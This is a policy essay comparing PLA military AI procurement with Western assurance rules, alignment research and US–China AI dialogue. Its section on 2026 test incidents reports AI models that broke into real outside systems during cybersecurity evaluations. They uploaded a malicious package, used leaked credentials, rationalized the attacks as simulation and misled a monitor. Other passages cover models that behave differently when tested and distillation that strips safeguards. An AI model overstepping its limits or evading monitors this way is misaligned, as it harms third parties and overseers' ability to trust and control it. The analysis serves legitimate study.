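*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. Most were tenders, procurement announcements, requests for quotations or early disclosures of what a unit intended to buy. The researchers selected them from a larger collection using keywords and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them. They then read a large share themselves and referred to the Chinese originals.

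They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data storage and factory automation, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They also didn't count notices by purpose, because many were vague or combined several purposes.

The study is a weak test of whether the PLA asks for safety features. It includes no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, even though a buyer is more likely to demand an emergency stop for a robot vehicle than for translation software. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers withheld citations because the documents are sensitive, so anyone who wants to check the originals for safety requirements has to ask the researchers.

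### What the units wanted

Units wanted software to find submarines, track satellites, translate foreign broadcasts, predict unrest and make deepfakes. The table pairs concerns from the journals with the closest requests that Probasco and colleagues describe.

| Concern | Closest request | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Records of ocean noise, water temperature and ship traffic | Whether peacetime data will suit a war |
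| Enemy interference | Algorithms that counter jamming; face recognition with "anti-spoofing features" | How well they resist new tricks |
| Security | Intrusion detection; AI tools to find cyber backdoors | Whether anyone checks AI models for hidden triggers |
| Testing | Three benchmark datasets for deepfake detectors | How many trials a targeting system must pass |
| Explainability | Displays that help operators notice odd network traffic | Whether a model must give reasons for its answers |
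| Human approval | Software that helps operators choose cyber defenses | Who approves a strike |

The purchases match the researchers' concerns most closely in the first three rows, which cover faults that would make a system fail in combat. This is consistent with the journals, where many authors wanted trustworthy AI for its military value. Explainability and human approval can also improve performance, but they may slow a system down.

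The request for deepfake detectors shows that a unit can write testing into a purchase. The unit asked for four detection models and the three benchmark datasets to compare them, and it required the system to recognize when someone had replaced a face or a whole head. Buying several models together with test data is good practice, provided the supplier doesn't train the models on the same datasets.

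Some requests for face recognition called for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and up to 97% accuracy on faces turned 60 degrees to the side. If the first figure means false matches, it's less strict than it looks. Another unit wanted storage for five million faces. At the one-in-10-million rate, a gate that compared each visitor with all five million would produce, on average, one false match for every two visitors.

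The study gives no comparable figures for targeting or command software. One reason may be that face recognition is a mature commercial product and its results, unlike command recommendations, are easy to score as right or wrong.

Two requests for ways to control autonomous systems come closest to addressing who is in charge. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for software that would support feedback on "human or agent scheduling", in which either a person or a program can assign tasks. Neither description specifies who has the final say.

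Omitting the approval step can also be sensible. Some units wanted software that would act automatically against a newly discovered network vulnerability. If an intruder were copying a gigabyte of files every second, they could copy 600 gigabytes during a ten-minute wait for an officer's approval.

McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that many notices require domestic technology. This is a form of control over who supplies the technology, known as 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable"). But buyers sometimes put performance ahead of using domestic suppliers. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, to run models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

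### Llama, DeepSeek and other open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. This suits a secretive military because its queries never leave its own network, but the developer can't enforce any safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warned that users could strip the safeguards from one Chinese open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

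The best-known early example is ChatBIT. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences and civilian universities built it from the American company Meta's Llama-13B to answer questions about military matters and open-source intelligence. Meta's license forbade military use. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that Chinese researchers found Llama's training data was too general and included too little Chinese, so they added military datasets and trained the model further.

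ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, using BLEU and ROUGE. These are general measures of how far a model's wording overlaps with a reference text, though Cheung calls them military-relevant. If the reference is "The brigade moved north on Tuesday," the wrong answer "The brigade moved south on Tuesday" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "On Tuesday the unit headed northward" shares only three. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an officer can rely on the model's answers.

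The developers seem to have known that current language models were unreliable. *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future (Haver, 2025), notes that the same article says these models hallucinate seriously and are unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence. The article admits a real weakness, but the admission also helps promote its remedy, a specially trained model.

Other researchers at the academy were more worried. In 2024, some warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. In a November 2023 article, others listed data leakage, black-box algorithms, biased values and a shortage of suitable training text, which is hard to fix because much of the best material is secret. They recommended using generative AI to assist intelligence staff and didn't claim that it could replace them.

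Defense companies tested Llama in simulations. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to set a jamming strategy against enemy radar while a second program made quick adjustments. The combination raised the reward score by about 25–31%, but this shows better jamming only as the simulator defined it. If the reward did not penalize jamming friendly radios, for example, the system could have jammed them without lowering its score.

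From early 2025, the military's attention shifted to DeepSeek. In March, a unit in Anhui province wanted to use DeepSeek in a cyber range (a closed network for practicing attack and defense) with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. In August, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another notice sought a DeepSeek-enabled system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

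Procurement requests are easier to find than evidence of use. Haver judges that the PLA probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence, but the evidence is a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, and contractors have reason to exaggerate. The House committees cited a 10 July notice for a cyber range with the same two functions as the Anhui one. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

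Isolation is the clearest precaution in these purchases. IANS describes a request for comments, issued in May, that required four families of Chinese models to run entirely on an internal military network without internet access. Isolation protects secrets but doesn't stop a model from inventing a missile's range. It can also make a model's knowledge more outdated, because someone has to bring in new information by hand. A PLA Daily article in August 2024 warned that language models resemble encyclopedias and can't replace up-to-date intelligence.

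Isolating a model can also come too late to protect the data used to build it. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. If the code was sensitive military code, as Reuters describes it, the unit exposed it to an American company's model while building a model meant to keep such material secret.

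The unit's method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Cheung (2026) argues in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the most valuable part of those outputs is the larger model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. For instance, if a smaller model were trained only on answers about ship recognition, its training data would contain no examples of the larger model refusing dangerous requests, so it might not learn to refuse them.

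Distillation also makes it easier to put AI on a weapon. In 2024, National University of Defense Technology researchers used it to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could support navigation and targeting decisions after losing its link. This puts into practice the extra autonomy that some authors wanted as a defense against jamming.

The checks reported in these accounts cover the quality of the text, performance in a simulation and the protection of secrets. None of the accounts describes a test of how often a model's false answers misled officers, or of whether officers noticed the errors.

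### A strike system that waits for the order to fire

Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, promotes its Intelligent Precision Strike System as highly autonomous. The system sends out drones, builds a picture of the battlefield from their data, tracks targets, plans strikes and passes firing information to weapons. A video at Norinco's booth at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 presented almost all of this as autonomous, except for giving the commands to fire. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* reports that the PLA used the system in an exercise.

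Norinco's description fits the PLA's rule that the commander decides, which Lim traced through years of PLA Daily articles. It probably also meets the Tsinghua glossary's definition of meaningful human control, but whether it meets the American definition depends on how much the person giving the command can see.

The system can carry out follow-up strikes, and the video, as reported, doesn't make clear whether each one needs a new command. If one command covered every strike on a target, a later shell might hit an ambulance that had arrived after the first, without anyone having decided to fire on the ambulance.

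A sales video is weak evidence because Norinco gains from advertising both speed and human control. Viewers also can't tell whether the fire command is a fixed part of the design or a setting that a customer can turn off. Euronews's *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) cites experts who say the extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite such displays.

### Haste or secrecy?

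The purchases could mean the PLA values speed and capability above caution. Many notices allow only three to six months for a project. If a supplier delivered a drone on the first day of a three-month contract and flew it once a day, 90 flights without a failure would show, with 90% confidence, only that the drone is at least about 97.5% reliable per flight. CSET's researchers argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China is experimenting with whatever is available instead of waiting for breakthroughs.

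But a short contract for a prototype doesn't mean the product will reach the battlefield quickly. Probasco and colleagues think many of the purchases are trials from which the PLA expects little. Building ten cheap prototypes and discarding eight can be a careful way to learn, as long as the other two are tested seriously before anyone relies on them. The *Foreign Affairs* article says the PLA "is delivering", which goes further than this evidence allows, because the February study concedes that the notices don't show whether any product worked or entered service.

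The safety requirements may instead be in classified specifications. A public notice has to attract bidders, many of them new to military work, and the buyer could give the winner a fuller document later. Publishing a maximum failure rate or the design of a stop command would also help an enemy. But the PLA published surprisingly specific requests about tracking satellites and making deepfakes, so secrecy doesn't easily explain why it would leave out a general requirement for human approval. And while the specifications stay secret, nobody can use them to show that the PLA is careful.

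Buyers may also simply not have known how to write such requirements, so leaving them out is not evidence that the military doesn't want them. The notices date from 2023 and 2024, before the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued its reliability standard. They also predate the PLA Daily's warning about sycophancy, which Liu reported in June 2026, so they can't show whether buyers took that warning seriously.

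Researchers could narrow this down by taking a random sample of the targeting and command software notices CSET already holds and searching the full texts for requirements for manual confirmation, stop commands, explanations and acceptance tests. If none of 300 sampled notices had such a requirement, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of CSET's notices for this software did. They would then need to run the same search on American notices for prototypes of similar size. If those lacked these requirements just as often, researchers could conclude little about China from the omission.

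Following individual projects would help more. If the first reading is right, units would place large orders soon after receiving a prototype, with no sign of testing. If the second is right, there should be indirect evidence of the secret requirements, such as contracts for test ranges and independent evaluators, or patents for confirmation and shutdown functions. The projects' own contracts and acceptance reports would be better evidence still, particularly a report showing that a unit rejected a fast and accurate system because its operator couldn't stop it.

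## How does this compare with Western assurance and alignment work?

The United States and Britain publish rules on human judgment, testing and shutdown. Such rules are hard to find in accounts of China's purchases. The officials and testers behind the American and British rules work on assurance, while a separate community, mostly at AI companies, universities and specialist institutes, works on alignment. Chinese defense writing is much closer to assurance than to alignment. But American policy has put more weight on speed since January 2026.

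### Western military rules up to 2025

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, explains how some of these principles affect testing. A system is traceable if the people concerned understand the technology and how developers built it. It is governable if forces can detect unintended consequences and deactivate it if it misbehaves.

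The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before fielding. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time that fits the commander's intent, or stop or get new orders.

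None of this requires a person to approve each target. A loitering munition with no radio link could meet the time rule by destroying itself after 20 minutes, but it would fail China's published test for an acceptable weapon because nobody could suspend it. On this point China's declared position is stricter than the American directive, although the directive binds American program managers and China's position is a diplomatic paper. The munition would also fit poorly with the Pentagon's principle that AI should be governable.

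The February 2025 test guidebook covers many of the problems Chinese engineers describe. It explains that the usual way of planning trials can make a learned system look more predictable than it is. Testers normally try a few conditions and assume that performance in between will be similar. But a drone's neural network may recognize trucks from 10 and 20 degrees above the horizon and fail at 15 for no obvious reason. The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately from the average, using attacks in which each result guides the next attempt.

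The guidebook also describes an "assurance package", a set of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's reliability standard contains nothing equivalent. But the guidebook is only advice, and it describes testing of generative AI as still at an early stage.

The Pentagon supplemented it with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A separate Pentagon manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers later trials. In the US Air Force, developmental testing focuses on flight safety and technical specifications, while operational testing examines tactics, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

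Britain uses a different standard of control. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires "meaningful human control", which teams achieve through human involvement suited to the context. The ministry doesn't publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system performs its task. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability.

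JSP 936 is more specific about who signs off on each use of AI. Each use gets one of five risk ratings. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organization concerned, major ones go to a defense-wide body such as an investment committee, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check.

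The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are working. Suppose a team rates a targeting program "moderate" because an operator checks every target. If operators in combat have only three seconds per check, the true risk may be severe, but the program would never have reached the second permanent secretary. The ministry also admits in its cover note that much of JSP 936 is an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools don't exist yet. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the directive requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate", although a system that tested well can fail six months into service.

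NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They give allies a shared vocabulary, but each member still tests and approves its own weapons.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. In it, the secretary told officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department also wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

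Thirty days is very little time for field trials. At one trial a day, 30 successes in a row would show with 90% confidence only that the model is at least about 93% reliable. Testers can run thousands of simulated trials in the same period, but those can't show how soldiers will use the model when they are tired.

The strategy also promises to eliminate "blockers", which seem to include test and evaluation. The sentence could also mean that testing is being blocked, but it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the first reading. Defense One (2026) reported that the blockers also included "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, but the memorandum doesn't list them there. A separate paragraph redefines responsible AI, rejecting models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models whose makers restrict lawful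 military uses.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives assurance more prominence. It requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed", which doesn't explicitly include shutting it down. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability comes close to alignment, which none of the five principles of 2020 addressed directly.

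The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Chinese planners have a similar aim when they call technology 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable"). The main difference is that Washington is guarding against its own suppliers as well as foreigners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* attributes this to American national security agencies running on AI infrastructure they don't own.

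EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum did set deadlines for new work on safety, including standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk, both due by 3 October. But it allows agencies to keep some of the test methods secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell how demanding the tests are.

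Most of the older documents were still in place in December 2026, as far as public records show:

- **Directive 3000.09.** The memorandum required an update by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described it as pending in late July, and a search in December found no public sign of it. The 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, therefore appears to stand.
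- **The test guidebook.** It remains on a list of guidance from the renamed department, the Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page.
- **JSP 936.** The Ministry of Defence called it the principal policy framework for military AI in a report that postdates the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in 2026.
- **The five principles of 2020.** Neither American document of 2026 cancels them by name. But the January strategy ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, so the principles are now a better guide to where the vocabulary came from than to what the Pentagon will require.

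The new version of Directive 3000.09 will have to deal with software as well as drones and missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a program that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Congress may also limit what the Pentagon can change by putting part of the directive into a statute, which a defense secretary cannot rewrite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

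### What reliability tests miss

A reliability test counts how often a system gets the intended result, so it can miss cases where the system breaks a rule to get it. Suppose a program completes 95 of 100 hacking exercises, but in five of those 95 it finds the answer by breaking into a computer outside the exercise. Its success rate is still 95%. Testers learn about the five intrusions only if they record violations separately, which requires deciding beforehand what counts as a violation.

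More trials don't necessarily show how a language model will behave in war. A fuse can't distinguish a test range from a battlefield, so its behavior in one is evidence of its behavior in the other. But a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently. If it does, 230 trials without a violation would support a claim about its behavior in tests but would be weak evidence of how it behaves in war.

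An AI system can perform well while pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring limits. To detect this, alignment researchers look into why a system acted as it did. They read the reasoning it writes down, rerun a situation with one clue changed, and examine activity inside the model.

Western assurance and alignment work overlap. The Pentagon's guidebook describes detecting "reward hacking", in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to earn them that its designers didn't intend, as a key function of testing. The guidebook also counts a model as trustworthy only if it does its job and dependably avoids undesirable actions. But most of its advice concerns perception and prediction, where a system can give a wrong answer but doesn't choose how to achieve a goal.

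### The test incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a secret file, called a flag, from a target computer. Testers told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

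Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. It found a disposable email service, registered an account and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this explanation, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model was reckless and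 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which they called biased reasoning.

Two other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model realized it was on the real internet and stopped, but it continued in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

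These cases show why a model's own account of its actions is weak evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept referring to a simulation. The company later said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. One of its automated monitors would have made the same mistake, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

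An assurance engineer would start with the faulty network and the instructions, which never specified the systems the models could attack. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but isolation is not a complete solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British test, reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

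The company's pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this serious. When it later simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Those rates are hard to apply to real use because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

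Anthropic was also investigating its own products, which gives it a reason to play down what it finds. It did publish the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an inquiry by METR, an independent evaluation group. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore evidence that capable models sometimes disregard limits to finish a job, but not that they seek power.

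Even the limited claim matters to a military. Suppose an exercise network is connected by mistake to a live air-defense battery, and a planning agent treats every sign of this as part of the exercise. The agent might still produce an excellent plan and identify its targets correctly, so it would pass a test that scored only the plan.

### The three approaches side by side

| | Chinese defense writing | Western military assurance | Alignment research |
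|---|---|---|---|
| Failure feared | Opaque or brittle systems, scarce data, enemy interference, escalation | Opaque or brittle systems, rare but severe errors, unintended attacks | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal, disregard for limits, different behavior in tests and in use |
| Meaning of control | The commander decides and people can suspend the weapon; the Party commands the commander | Appropriate human judgment (US) or meaningful human control (UK), with means to deactivate | The system accepts limits and correction even when they obstruct its task |
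| Method of proof | Trials, simulations, robustness scores, expert grades | Trials, deliberate attacks, assurance packages, reviews before fielding | Reruns with changed clues, analysis of written reasoning and internal activity |
| Who is accountable | Commanders, under the Party | Commanders and named officials, under elected leaders | Mainly the developer, often under its own policies |
| What is published | Articles, methods and association standards, but few results | Directives and guidance, but few results for particular weapons | Methods, results and some transcripts, though companies choose what to release |

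### Do the two militaries share the same worries?

Chinese and Western researchers largely agree on the technical problems with AI systems. The Pentagon's guidebook lists opacity, sensitivity to small changes in input and dependence on training data among the main difficulties of testing AI, and Chinese engineers complain about all three. Both sides also use the same remedies, such as Shapley values to explain a model's output and deliberate attacks to find the model's weak points.

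Automation bias is also a concern in both Chinese and Western work. JSP 936 warns that plausible but wrong output from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. It recommends identifying other sources of information wherever AI advises an operator. With a second source, an officer can notice when the AI is wrong, which the PLA Daily's critics of sycophantic AI would also want.

This agreement is weaker evidence of a common outlook than it seems, because engineers can agree on why a classifier fails and still disagree about when to use it. The two militaries also use similar neural networks, which have similar faults, and their engineers read the same civilian research. Some Chinese articles on the weaknesses of military AI are about American programs.

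The two sides also worry about data for different reasons. Chinese authors fear that their country has no recent combat records. In its January strategy, the Pentagon claims an advantage from two decades of data from military and intelligence operations. That data may be less useful than the strategy suggests, because training a model to find pickup trucks in the desert does little to prepare it to find destroyers.

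Chinese and Western work differ more clearly on political control. In the PLA, a commander's authority comes from the Party, and Chinese authors can't question this in print. The White House memorandum describes a chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the military. Both governments want AI to obey their chain of command, but an American court or legislature can dispute an order from the top.

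American policy also has political requirements. The January strategy makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI and gives officials 90 days to create benchmarks for it. RAND found no PLA journal article specifically about making AI politically reliable, so the Pentagon has been more explicit in public on this narrow subject. People will disagree about which answers are objective, but a benchmark for a model's answers is very different from a duty to serve one party.

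Western and Chinese rules also differ in how public they are. Anyone can download the American guidebooks, while a search found no published Chinese national military standard devoted to AI. Western disclosure is still incomplete. The public version of JSP 936 replaces many references with "extant internal policy", its second part isn't available to the general public, and the White House memorandum provides for a classified annex. Readers can see what Western testers should do, but usually not how a particular weapon performed.

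Outsiders can also challenge Western militaries. A House of Lords committee investigated AI in weapons, and ministers had to answer publicly in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The UK Ministry of Defence has also released discussions by its advisers, such as the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). In Washington, think tanks publish proposals for better testing, such as CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025). Chinese scholars also debate these subjects, but no elected legislature or independent court in China can force the PLA to reply.

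### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Outside scrutiny doesn't guarantee restraint, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

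The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's view that the company's ability to influence its models is a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

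Government policy now favors suppliers that set no such limits. The January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The department had plenty of other suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the department reached agreements with eight AI companies in May to use their products on classified networks.

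The government has a reasonable argument about accountability. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that could disable a model during a battle would endanger the troops who relied on it. The counterargument is strongest where a developer's limits reflect technical knowledge, because the developer may be the first to know that a model isn't good enough for a lawful use. But the objection to surveillance of Americans would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

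The dispute also exposes a conflict between assurance and alignment. Suppose a model carries out 99 of 100 lawful orders and refuses the last because it judges the target to be a hospital. A reliability test would record one failure. An alignment researcher would want to know whether the target was a hospital and who had the authority to set that limit, the model's developers or its military users. "Steerability" in the White House memorandum covers how well people can shape a model's objectives, but leaves open whose objectives should prevail.

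The PLA's official answer is simpler because the Party has the last word. Anthropic could at least sue the US government, and one judge on the appeals panel dissented, but the lawsuit has not so far won the limits Anthropic asked for. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have brought a comparable lawsuit against the PLA.

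## Where are technical dialogue or shared standards plausible?

Chinese and American engineers struggle with many of the same faults in military AI, so they have plenty to discuss. Their governments have started talking, though mostly about broad principles and through economic officials. Technical exchange is most plausible on subjects where each side benefits from what it learns even if the other breaks its promises.

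### The official record since 2024

The Chinese and US governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI calls for a prudent and responsible approach, as the state broadcaster CCTV recounts in *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The pledge covers the decision itself, but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response.

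In February 2026, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries present. The voluntary declaration called for robust testing and clear chains of command. Both militaries already endorse those aims, so disagreement about testing probably doesn't explain the refusals.

The United States and China made more progress in bilateral talks. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Its first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

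Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both, with the next round due in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

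Accounts differ on whether the channel is running yet. In early October, CCTV quoted Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, as saying he understood that it already was. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

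Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These commitments differ in scope, because a drone's choice to fire at one truck is a military decision but probably not a major military action. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who only turned the drone on that morning. Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

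Washington has also limited how far the talks can go. Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

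### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

Track II dialogues bring together experts who do not formally represent their governments, such as scholars and retired officers, so they can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. In the series that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019, an American and a Chinese participant often write separately about the same problem and publish both answers. This approach produced the parallel glossaries, and it shows disagreements that a joint text could obscure.

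In an exchange published in November 2025, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking the kinds of military crisis that AI might cause, so that governments could decide which to tackle first. She acknowledged that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any of them is. Xiao (2025) replied in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, welcoming the ranking as a starting point but putting more weight on the "security dilemma", in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. Xiao wants the two sides to identify subjects too sensitive for cooperation, and then exchange safety principles and best practices in less sensitive areas.

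Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published paired proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang had co-written the 2025 article warning that American military AI could encourage a preemptive nuclear strike. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes what each wants:

- **Sisson** would give only people the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell.
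- **Jiang** would forbid AI to decide independently to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Both proposals on nuclear command systems address attacks that nobody ordered. As AsiaOne describes them, neither would stop a person from deliberately ordering an attack. That makes them easier for a military to accept, but they would do little to reassure a country that fears a planned first strike.

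Jiang and Xiao both call for "red lines", but Jiang means actions that countries must not take, while Xiao means topics on which they can't cooperate. Endorsing "red lines" at a meeting would therefore settle very little unless the participants said which kind they meant.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a further discussion that Brookings hosted in October. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement resembles parts of the proposals, but both governments had backed human control long before, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the proposals influenced the agreement.

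Some Chinese participants doubt that the militaries are ready for technical work. Sun Chenghao, writing in the report by Xiao and colleagues, wants them to deepen the principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Sun sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

### Three tests for a subject

A subject is more promising for dialogue or shared standards if both sides gain from discussing it, can do so without revealing what their weapons can do, and can check each other's compliance.

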